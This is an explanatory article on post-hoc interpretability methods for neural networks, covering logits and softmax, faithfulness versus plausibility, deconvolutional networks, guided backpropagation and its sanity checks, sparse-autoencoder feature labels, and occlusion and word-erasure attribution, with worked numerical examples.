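# Explaining a language model's predictions by removal, local approximation and contrast: from Zeiler and Fergus and LIME to contrastive attribution

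## What it means to explain one prediction after the fact

Post-hoc explanation means working out what in the input led an already trained model to make a particular prediction. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this for image-recognition networks in 2013. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where the question is often why the model wrote one word and not another. People want such explanations partly for practical reasons. In fact-checking, for example, users want to know how a model reached a verdict so that they can decide how far to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Looking inside the model is not enough by itself, because its parameters are numerous and unlabeled. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion of them.

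### From text to scores

A very simple classifier needs no post-hoc method, and it shows what a complete explanation would look like. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through one that labels a short film review as positive or negative. It reduces the review to six numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products along with a constant of 0.1. (The weights are made up for the example.)

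| Property of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Natural log of the length (66) | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The total is z = 0.83, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The total is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative".

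The last column accounts for the score exactly, but a feature's contribution depends on its baseline, the value that stands in for the feature when it is missing. With the length row at zero, the score would fall to −2.1 and the probability to 0.11. This drop does not by itself show that the review counts as positive because it is long, since a zero in that row stands for a review of one word (the log of 1 is 0). Compared with a review of 30 words, the length adds only about 0.55 to the score.

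A language model is also a kind of classifier, with every possible next word as a class. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that assigns probabilities to possible next words given the words so far. In practice, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens.

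The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and adds in information about the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms these lists again and again, mixing information from earlier tokens into later ones. The numbers computed along the way are the hidden units. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix, and out comes a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits u into probabilities p:

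pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Suppose a model is continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for" and its vocabulary has only four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to every logit would change none of these probabilities, because the factor e^10 cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, only differences between logits carry meaning. The logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", so "all" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable. If deleting a word from the prompt raises the logit of "all" by 1, we can't tell how its probability changes without knowing what happened to the other logits.

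To produce text, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, such as 0.77 for "the" after "So long and thanks for all". It then appends the token to the input and runs again. Each generated token is therefore an output at one step and an input at every later step. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that this splits "explaining the output" into several different questions.

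### What a post-hoc method works with

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes post-hoc methods as those that provide explanations after a model is trained and generally work for any kind of model. Most of them divide the input into features (pixel patches, tokens, words, sentences) and give each feature an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output. If the features are the n tokens of a text, the explanation is a list of n numbers, which software usually displays as highlighting.

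A list of per-token scores can't show how tokens relate to each other. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim against a passage of evidence, and both mention the Rodney King riots. Per-token scores can mark "Rodney" as important, but they can't show that the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence is what mattered. Some researchers therefore score pairs of tokens or phrases.

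Methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. Some require only running the model on changed inputs and comparing the outputs. Gradient methods require access to the model's weights, because they calculate how fast the output would change with each number in the input embeddings. Others read or overwrite the hidden units. Someone who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can usually only change the input and compare outputs, and may not see the logits.

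### Three questions that are easy to confuse

One can ask what a hidden unit responds to, which inputs the output depends on, or what steps the model takes to compute the output. A toy program in Mueller's (2026) lecture slides, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, helps distinguish these questions. It labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, as a good sentiment model would, but it only checks a list of keywords. "Great", "good" and "love" give Positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" give Negative, and a text with none of these gives Positive by default.

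We know the program's steps exactly, and we can test what its output depends on by deleting words. Without "hated", the second sentence matches no keyword and its label flips to Positive, so the label depended on that word. Without "great", the first sentence also matches no keyword, but its label stays Positive. A removal experiment would give "great" a score of zero, even though the program returned Positive because it found "great". Both are true, because whether the label changes without a word is a different question from how the program produced the label.

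A third kind of fact is what a hidden unit responds to, and the check for "hate" can be treated as such a unit. To learn what it responds to, we could run many sentences through the program and collect those that switch it on. These would include sentences containing "hated", but also sentences containing "whatever", which has the same four letters in it, so the program labels "Whatever you do, see it" Negative. Neither of the original sentences reveals this. But a unit's response does not establish that it matters to a given output. If the program goes through its rules in order, a review containing both "great" and "hate" would be Positive even without "hate".

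With a real language model, nobody has the keyword list. Researchers can measure dependence fairly directly, but anything they conclude from it about the steps is an inference.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Earlier work had often conflated the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction is correct, and that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the highlighted words resemble those that human annotators picked.

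Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations help users even though they all misreport what the model relied on. The system highlights words in the input and presents them as the reasons for the model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they do better at their task with the system than without it. If there are only two possible answers, a user who reverses every answer that comes with highlighted punctuation will never be wrong. No real system could work quite like this, since it would have to know the right answers beforehand, but any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct answers will improve users' performance.

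Their example of why the distinction matters in practice is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the actual basis for the prediction. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot be used to check faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Nobody can observe the true reasoning directly either, so researchers must rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, as Sun notes. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against exempting models that their designers call inherently interpretable, because that claim also needs testing. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses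 information and will be wrong for some inputs. It is therefore more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

These definitions are still in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both, along with the graded view. But the definitions are loose, since "reasoning process" has no agreed meaning for a neural network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more precise definition that can be checked. Attribution scores count as faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens to the output under a stated family of interventions, and if the model's training prepared it for inputs altered in those ways. This definition covers what the output depends on, but not the steps that produce it. In the keyword program, for example, a score of zero for "great" meets the condition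 on predicted effects because deleting the word doesn't change the output.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Many post-hoc methods remove something and see what changes. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 of them, including several of the most widely used. A longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are the same except that one lacks some circumstance. It is hard to keep everything else the same when part of a sentence is removed. According to Covert and colleagues, three choices are enough to specify any of these methods.

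**How to remove a feature.** Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something, such as zeros, a default value like grey for an image, or an average over many possible replacements. Covert and colleagues observe that some techniques do not fully remove the feature. For example, a mountain can still be recognized in a blurred photograph. Other techniques retrain a separate model for each set of features. The predictions with and without a feature then come from different models, so the score describes the data at least as much as it describes the original model.

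The behaviour to explain can be the prediction itself, as a probability or as log odds, the model's error on one example, or its average error over a whole dataset. A feature that strongly raises a prediction but makes it less accurate gets a high score for the prediction and a negative score for accuracy.

A feature's measured influence depends on how it is summarised, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither word, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.92 with both. Removing one word from the full review lowers the probability by 0.02, so each word seems nearly irrelevant, but adding one word when both are absent raises it by 0.40, so each seems decisive. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives each word 0.21. It also takes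 far more computation. For a text of 20 tokens, removing features one at a time takes 20 altered inputs, while an exact Shapley calculation needs all 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million.

Newer methods also fit the scheme. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the model's response given the full prompt by the response's probability when that token's position could hold any token in the vocabulary, then taking the logarithm. The table lists this method beside five older ones, which it classifies as Covert and colleagues do.

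| Method | What replaces a removed feature | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| PredDiff | Average over values likely given the other features | Prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| LIME, for images | A default value, such as grey | Prediction | Weights of a fitted additive model |
| SHAP | Average over values, with or without regard to the other features | Prediction | Shapley value |
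| Permutation test | Values drawn from the data without regard to the other features | Error over a dataset | Remove each feature alone |
| *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | Any token in the vocabulary | Log probability of the response | Remove each feature alone |

Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in what they put in place of the removed input, which for text means what counts as a missing word. LIME and SHAP differ from them mainly in how they summarize the results. Contrastive methods for language models explain the difference between the logits of two tokens, the target that the model produced and a foil that it might have produced instead, rather than the score of one token.

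Some approaches fall outside the classification. The deconvolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus used projects a hidden unit's activity back onto the image to show what the unit responds to. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different output, and it includes no scores. Activation patching replaces an internal state of the model with one from another run and measures the change in the output, which applies the same logic of intervention to the steps of the computation.

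## Projecting a hidden unit's activity back to the input: the deconvolutional network

Training determines what each hidden unit in an image network responds to. In 2013, researchers could mostly inspect only the first layer, where a unit's weights act directly on pixels and can be viewed as a small image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted similar images for the deeper layers. They argued that without such images, building better models came down to trial and error.

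Zeiler and Fergus studied a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The grid of results is a feature map, and each number in it is the activation of one hidden unit. ("Feature" here means a learned pattern, not a part of the input that receives a score.) A rectifier turns negative numbers into zeros, and max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small region. The next layer repeats these steps on the resulting maps.

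### Running the network backwards

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, uses a convolutional network's filters and pooling regions in reverse. Zeiler and colleagues had proposed it in 2011 as a way to learn from unlabeled images, but here it is used only to examine a trained network. The researcher runs an image through the trained network, picks one activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and passes the result back through the deconvnet to the input.

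The deconvolutional network projects activity back through each layer in three steps. The first is unpooling. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so the network records the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in what are called switches. Unpooling returns each value to its recorded position and fills the positions around it with zeros. Next, a rectifier sets negative values to zero, because the activations in the forward pass were never negative either. Finally, the transposed filter spreads each value over the positions it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights. These steps repeat for each lower layer until the projection reaches the pixels.

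For example, a network might have a single filter and take a one-dimensional image of five pixels as input. The filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it responds where brightness rises from left to right.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 0, 0, 3, 3, 1 |
| Filter | 0, 3, 0, −2 |
| Rectify | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Max-pool in pairs | 3, 0 (switch for the 3: second place) |
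| Choose the 3 and unpool it | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Rectify | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Transposed filter | 0, −3, 3, 0, 0 |

The projection is a dark pixel beside a bright one, located where the brightness rises in the original. The later drop from 3 to 1 is absent because it did not contribute to the chosen unit's activation. The position of the edge comes from the switch, which is determined by this particular image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore describe a projection as resembling a small piece of the original picture, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation.

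### What the pictures showed

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation images, projected each one separately, and showed the projections beside the matching image patches. Using nine examples instead of only the strongest shows how much the patches that activate a feature map can vary.

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to features more specific to particular classes, such as dog faces in one map and birds' legs in another. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in quite different poses. The nine patches for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

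The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus redesign the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had set a record on ImageNet in 2012. Its first-layer filters captured very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Its second-layer projections contained aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. After they reduced the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2, the aliasing disappeared and classification improved.

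That is good evidence that the pictures are useful to engineers, but weaker evidence that the projections are accurate, since the first-layer problem was visible in the filters themselves and a redesign can succeed for reasons other than the one that prompted it. Covering parts of an image with a grey square gave more direct support for their accuracy, because activity in a feature map fell sharply when the square hid the structure that the projection showed.

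### Three rules at the rectifier

About a month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the class score instead of a hidden unit. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the weights would show which pixels matter. A deep network is not so simple, but near a given image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

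Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. A saliency map shows the absolute values of these rates, taking the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. One backward pass computes the whole map. The map describes only the effect of very small changes, so a pixel can have a gradient of zero even if blacking it out would alter the score.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as the gradient. Both use the same flipped filters to go back through a convolution, and both send the signal back through max-pooling to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet records in its switches. They differ only at the rectifier, where the gradient rule zeroes the signal wherever the rectifier's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet zeroes it wherever the signal being passed back is itself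 negative.

Guided backpropagation applies both rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it because they had built a network without max-pooling. With no switches, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. Here is what each rule does at three units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the rectifier on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 |
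| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient passes on | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unit A was active, and the −1 means that more activity there would lower the output. The gradient keeps this negative value, while the other two rules set it to zero. Unit B was off, so it contributed nothing, yet the deconvnet passes a signal of 4 through it. Guided backpropagation keeps only unit C, which was active and raised the output.

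Guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several methods and judged its pictures the sharpest. But only the gradient's numbers have a defined meaning, as rates of change. As Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation do not compute a true gradient, so a separate argument is needed to establish what their pictures mean.

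### Much the same picture for every class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and projected back from several class scores. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation each produced almost the same picture for every class. An explanation should vary more than this, because the reasons for "tabby" should differ from the reasons for a class that isn't in the photograph.

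Their account begins with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For a patch y of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters wᵢ that fired on it, each multiplied by its weight Vᵢ towards the chosen class, and leaves out any filter whose class weight is negative:

Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

If a patch of two pixels is (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two fire. Their sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. Filters that fire on a patch have a positive component along it, and their other components cancel in the sum. If there are hundreds of copies of each filter, with random class weights, dropping the negative weights removes about half the copies of each kind, so the sum still points along (1, 0). Choosing another class changes which copies are kept but hardly changes the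 sum. The gradient keeps the negative weights too, so positive and negative copies largely cancel, leaving noise.

The deconvnet needs max-pooling to produce the same effect. Without pooling, its sum also includes filters that did not fire, and these cancel the ones that did. With pooling, the switches mostly point to units that fired, so the sum is close to that of guided backpropagation. This fits the five-pixel example, where the switch supplied the position of the edge.

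Small filters also help, because fewer of them are needed to average out the noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that, with filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1. In their tests, a network without local filters produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

For trained weights, which are not random, the argument relies more on measurement than on proof. Trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction is only partial. But the later, fully connected layers of VGG-16 barely affected which patches survived. Over 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more under the gradient than under the other two rules. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network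 classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

These tests concern pictures of class scores, so they bear less directly on Zeiler and Fergus's work on single units in the middle layers. Zeiler and Fergus chose their nine patches by running the network forwards, so the backward rule doesn't affect which patches were chosen. The patches alone show that one map favours dog faces. The conclusion that another map responds to grass is less secure, because its patches looked unrelated and the conclusion depended on what the projection left out. Hiding the grass and measuring the unit's activity would test it.

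### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and measuring how similar the maps stayed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so any map that matched one from a network trained on the true labels could not depend on a real relation between images and labels.

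Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation failed. In the most extreme case, the guided backpropagation picture for a network that estimated children's ages from skeletal X-rays was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared such pictures to the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A viewer who sees an object's outline highlighted can easily mistake it for the reason for the classification.

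In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same fault in the deconvnet and in most of the newer methods that alter the backward rules. Of the eight they examined, only DeepLIFT, which works with differences from a reference input, properly accounted for the later layers. Several of the others multiply the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, and with each multiplication the result depends less on the starting values. Suppose each of two units keeps two thirds of its own value and takes one third of the other's. After five such steps, (1, 0) becomes about (0.502, 0.498), and (0, 1) becomes about (0.498, 0.502). The choice of class sets the starting values, so it has almost no effect on the values assigned to the pixels.

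The randomisation tests have drawn two main objections. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both depend on it, and an accurate method would then highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem, including one where each picture paired an object that decided the label, such as an espresso, with one that didn't, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one.

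So the method does depend on the model to some extent. We would also expect this from partial reconstruction, because training determines which patches survive. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, so their result does not show that guided backpropagation can distinguish two classes within one network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that a method can do well on the test just by being noisy, as gradients are, because two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a lake in the background, no upper layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred regions of the image and checked whether the map's scores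 matched the change in output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient methods.

Passing a randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for a method, but failing one still counts against it. This is particularly true when every weight was random, as with the X-rays, because no trained lower layers could then explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld's objection may still apply to the X-rays, which show little besides the bones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and reports that results also depend on how the weights are randomised. It again found that methods with unmodified gradients were sensitive to the weights.

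### Labelling units in language models

Researchers still use plain gradients with language models and name units after the inputs that activate them most, but they did not adopt the backward projection. Transformers, the networks used in language models, have no max-pooling and so no switches, and the projection would end in embeddings, which can't be viewed as a picture.

The units now usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. There are too many of these units, called features in the literature, for people to label, so a language model reads the text excerpts that activate each one most strongly and writes a short description as its label. Researchers use these labels to audit models and to read attribution graphs, which trace influence from unit to unit.

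Looking only at the strongest examples gives a partial view, since a unit may respond weakly to something quite different. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, in which a labelling model writes a description of the unit from up to ten of its strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. A different model then uses the description to predict whether the unit is active on new excerpts, including difficult ones that activate a similar unit but not this one.

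Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a unit's label still holds when the same content is worded differently. Karne chose units of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, whose labels described content. Each unit was active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Karne then checked whether the units stayed active on other versions of the sentence. Serbian was a good test because its Latin and Cyrillic spellings convert exactly into each other.

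| Layer | Inactive on reworded English | Inactive on Serbian, Latin script | Inactive on Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One unit labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. In a manual check of some of the units that failed, the labels were largely accurate for the examples behind them, so such failures can't be predicted from the label alone. The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat inflated, because Karne selected the units for being active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. The study also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, and another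 unit may have been active instead where the labelled one was inactive.

A label can also describe correctly when a unit is active but mislead about what the unit does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a unit in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The examples that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". When asked about its identity, the model normally gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers. They then amplified the unit by adding its direction to the model's hidden state. At a moderate strength the model shifted to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the effect may be damage to the model. The result was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a similar unit replaced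 the disclaimers with a collective "we". A reader of the label would expect suppression to reduce the disclaimers, but not to produce the new voice.

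## Removing part of the input and measuring the change in the prediction

Another way to find out what a prediction depends on is to run the model again with part of the input missing. The prediction difference of feature i is the output for the full input x minus the output without i:

PDᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

If a model assigns a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and deleting "superb" lowers this to 0.60, the prediction difference of "superb" is 0.30. A negative score would mean that the word lowered the probability. A prediction difference is a measured change in the output, unlike the picture produced by a deconvolutional network.

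Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed the method in 2008 to explain individual predictions of any classifier that outputs probabilities. To remove a feature, they averaged the classifier's output over values the feature might have had. Later researchers often used simpler forms of removal. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey square, a technique now known as occlusion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, deleted words from texts and set individual numbers inside a model to zero.

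### The dog's face and the car's wheel

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. They moved the grey square across a photograph and at each position recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activity of one feature map in the top convolutional layer. They chose the map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

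One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the network predicted "pomeranian". When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In this photograph, the strongest feature map also responded to the face, the part that mattered most to the output.

In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a third photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier was sensitive to a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier using many feature maps.

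For example, suppose the text map has an activity of 10, and each unit of activity adds 0.1 to the logit of the correct class. A wheel map has an activity of only 4, but each unit adds 2. Covering the text then lowers the logit by 1, while covering the wheel lowers it by 8. A map's activity depends on the layers below it, but its effect on the output also depends on the layers above. So even an accurate picture of what a unit detects can't show that the prediction depended on that unit. Similarly, the drop in probability from covering the wheel shows that the wheel mattered, but not which units detected it, or whether any single unit did.

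Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to study the hidden units. They masked the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and checked whether each unit's activity changed in the same direction in all five. In layer 5, their measure of disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. They took this as a sign that the network matches parts of one dog to the same parts of another, without having been programmed to. In layer 7 the gap almost vanished (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). Five photographs are a small sample, but the comparison with random parts makes it unlikely that a grey patch placed anywhere would have had the same effect.

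### Probability and weight of evidence

How large a change looks depends on the scale. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's preferred measure, the weight of evidence, is the prediction difference in log odds:

WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Here c is the class and p its probability. The unit is the bit, and a score of 1 bit means that removing the feature halves the odds. The same two falls look very different on three scales:

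| Scale | From 0.9 to 0.5 | From 0.999 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.009 |
| Log probability | 0.85 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Log odds (weight of evidence) | 3.17 bits | 3.33 bits |

In the first case, the odds fall from 9 to 1. In the second, the feature looks negligible on the probability scale, but the odds fall from 999 to 99, a slightly larger factor, because the combined probability of all other answers rises tenfold.

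Log odds also match the way a simple classifier adds up evidence. In the film-review classifier, setting the count of positive words to zero removes 7.5 from the total, or 10.8 bits, whatever else the review contains. The change in probability depends on the starting total. The probability falls from 0.70 to about 0.001 for the review in the example, but only from 0.99995 to 0.92 for a review with a starting total of 10.

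However, log odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) avoid this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* by first replacing p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. This adjustment can change which of two falls in probability is larger. With 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 stays almost unchanged at 3.16 bits, but the fall from 0.999 to 0.99, originally the larger of the two, shrinks to 2.62 bits.

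### Sliding patches and hidden layers

Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the 2008 method to image networks. They expected the loss of a single pixel to have little effect on a network's prediction, so they removed square patches, usually 10 pixels wide. At each position, they filled the patch ten times with pixels sampled to fit the surrounding ones, averaged the network's probabilities and calculated the weight of evidence. Because the patches overlapped, each pixel's score was the average over all the patches that contained it.

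This takes a lot of computation. An image 224 pixels square has 215² = 46,225 positions for the patch, so ten samples at each require about 462,000 runs of the network, whereas a gradient map takes a single backward pass. On a graphics processor, one image took an average of 20 minutes with the network AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. An earlier version of the paper, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), used twice as many samples and took half an hour, one hour and five hours respectively.

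Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers. But the signs of single-pixel scores were hard to interpret, and very large patches gave blurred maps. The maps for large patches were not simply averages of the maps for small ones, so removing neighbouring pixels together has effects that don't appear when they are removed separately.

The signs are easier to interpret with medium-sized patches. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face counted towards "cockatoo" and parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body was evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf". In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, VGG's prediction depended heavily on the basket, and its second choice was "parachute", so they presume that the network had learned to distinguish balloons from parachutes by the basket. The scores show only that the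 prediction depended on the basket. If the explanation is right, removing the basket should also raise the probability of "parachute".

The method extends to hidden layers. The output can be the activity z of any unit, and the removed feature can be a pixel or a unit hᵢ in an earlier layer h:

ADᵢ = z(h) − average of z with hᵢ replaced

This activation difference is a plain subtraction, because activations are not probabilities and so have no odds. Zintgraf and colleagues used it to find which pixels raised or lowered the activity of feature maps in GoogLeNet. One map in the middle of the network responded mostly to animals' eyes, and another mostly to the background.

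Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans, using a logistic regression classifier that distinguished HIV patients from healthy people. Researchers in that field often display the classifier's weights, which are the same for every patient, whereas the prediction differences were specific to each scan and less scattered. But the classifier was right only 69.3% of the time on a balanced dataset, where guessing would give 50%. A map of these differences can accurately show what the classifier depends on and still be a poor guide to the disease, and Zintgraf and colleagues did not claim that their maps were medically valid.

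### Erasing words and parts of word vectors

Li and colleagues applied removal at several levels of a text model. They measured the effect on S, the negative log probability of the correct label, relative to its starting value:

importance = (S without the feature − S) / S

(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the reported scores follow this version.) The score is computed for the correct label, which may differ from the model's answer, so a negative score means the feature pushed the model towards a mistake.

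They first trained small networks on tasks such as identifying a word's part of speech, using ready-made embeddings of 50 numbers per word. Then they set each of the 50 numbers to zero in turn. With GloVe, a common set of embeddings, the 31st number dominated almost every task. It was correlated with how common the word is (R² = 0.55). When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th number became dominant, and it was also correlated with word frequency. After they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. The 31st number had a high score because the original networks relied on it, but the embeddings contained enough other information to do the tasks without it.

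Importance was more evenly spread in the higher layers, where individual hidden units mostly had low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that the final decision is robust to changes in any one of these units, but a layer full of low-scoring units can still be indispensable as a whole.

For whole words, they compared three networks that rate film reviews on a five-point scale. All three read a text word by word and carry a summary forward. The two LSTMs also have gates that control what the summary retains, and one of them reads the text in both directions. Deleting a word that expresses a strong opinion generally affected the LSTMs more, though not in every case:

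| Deleted word | Two-way LSTM | One-way LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
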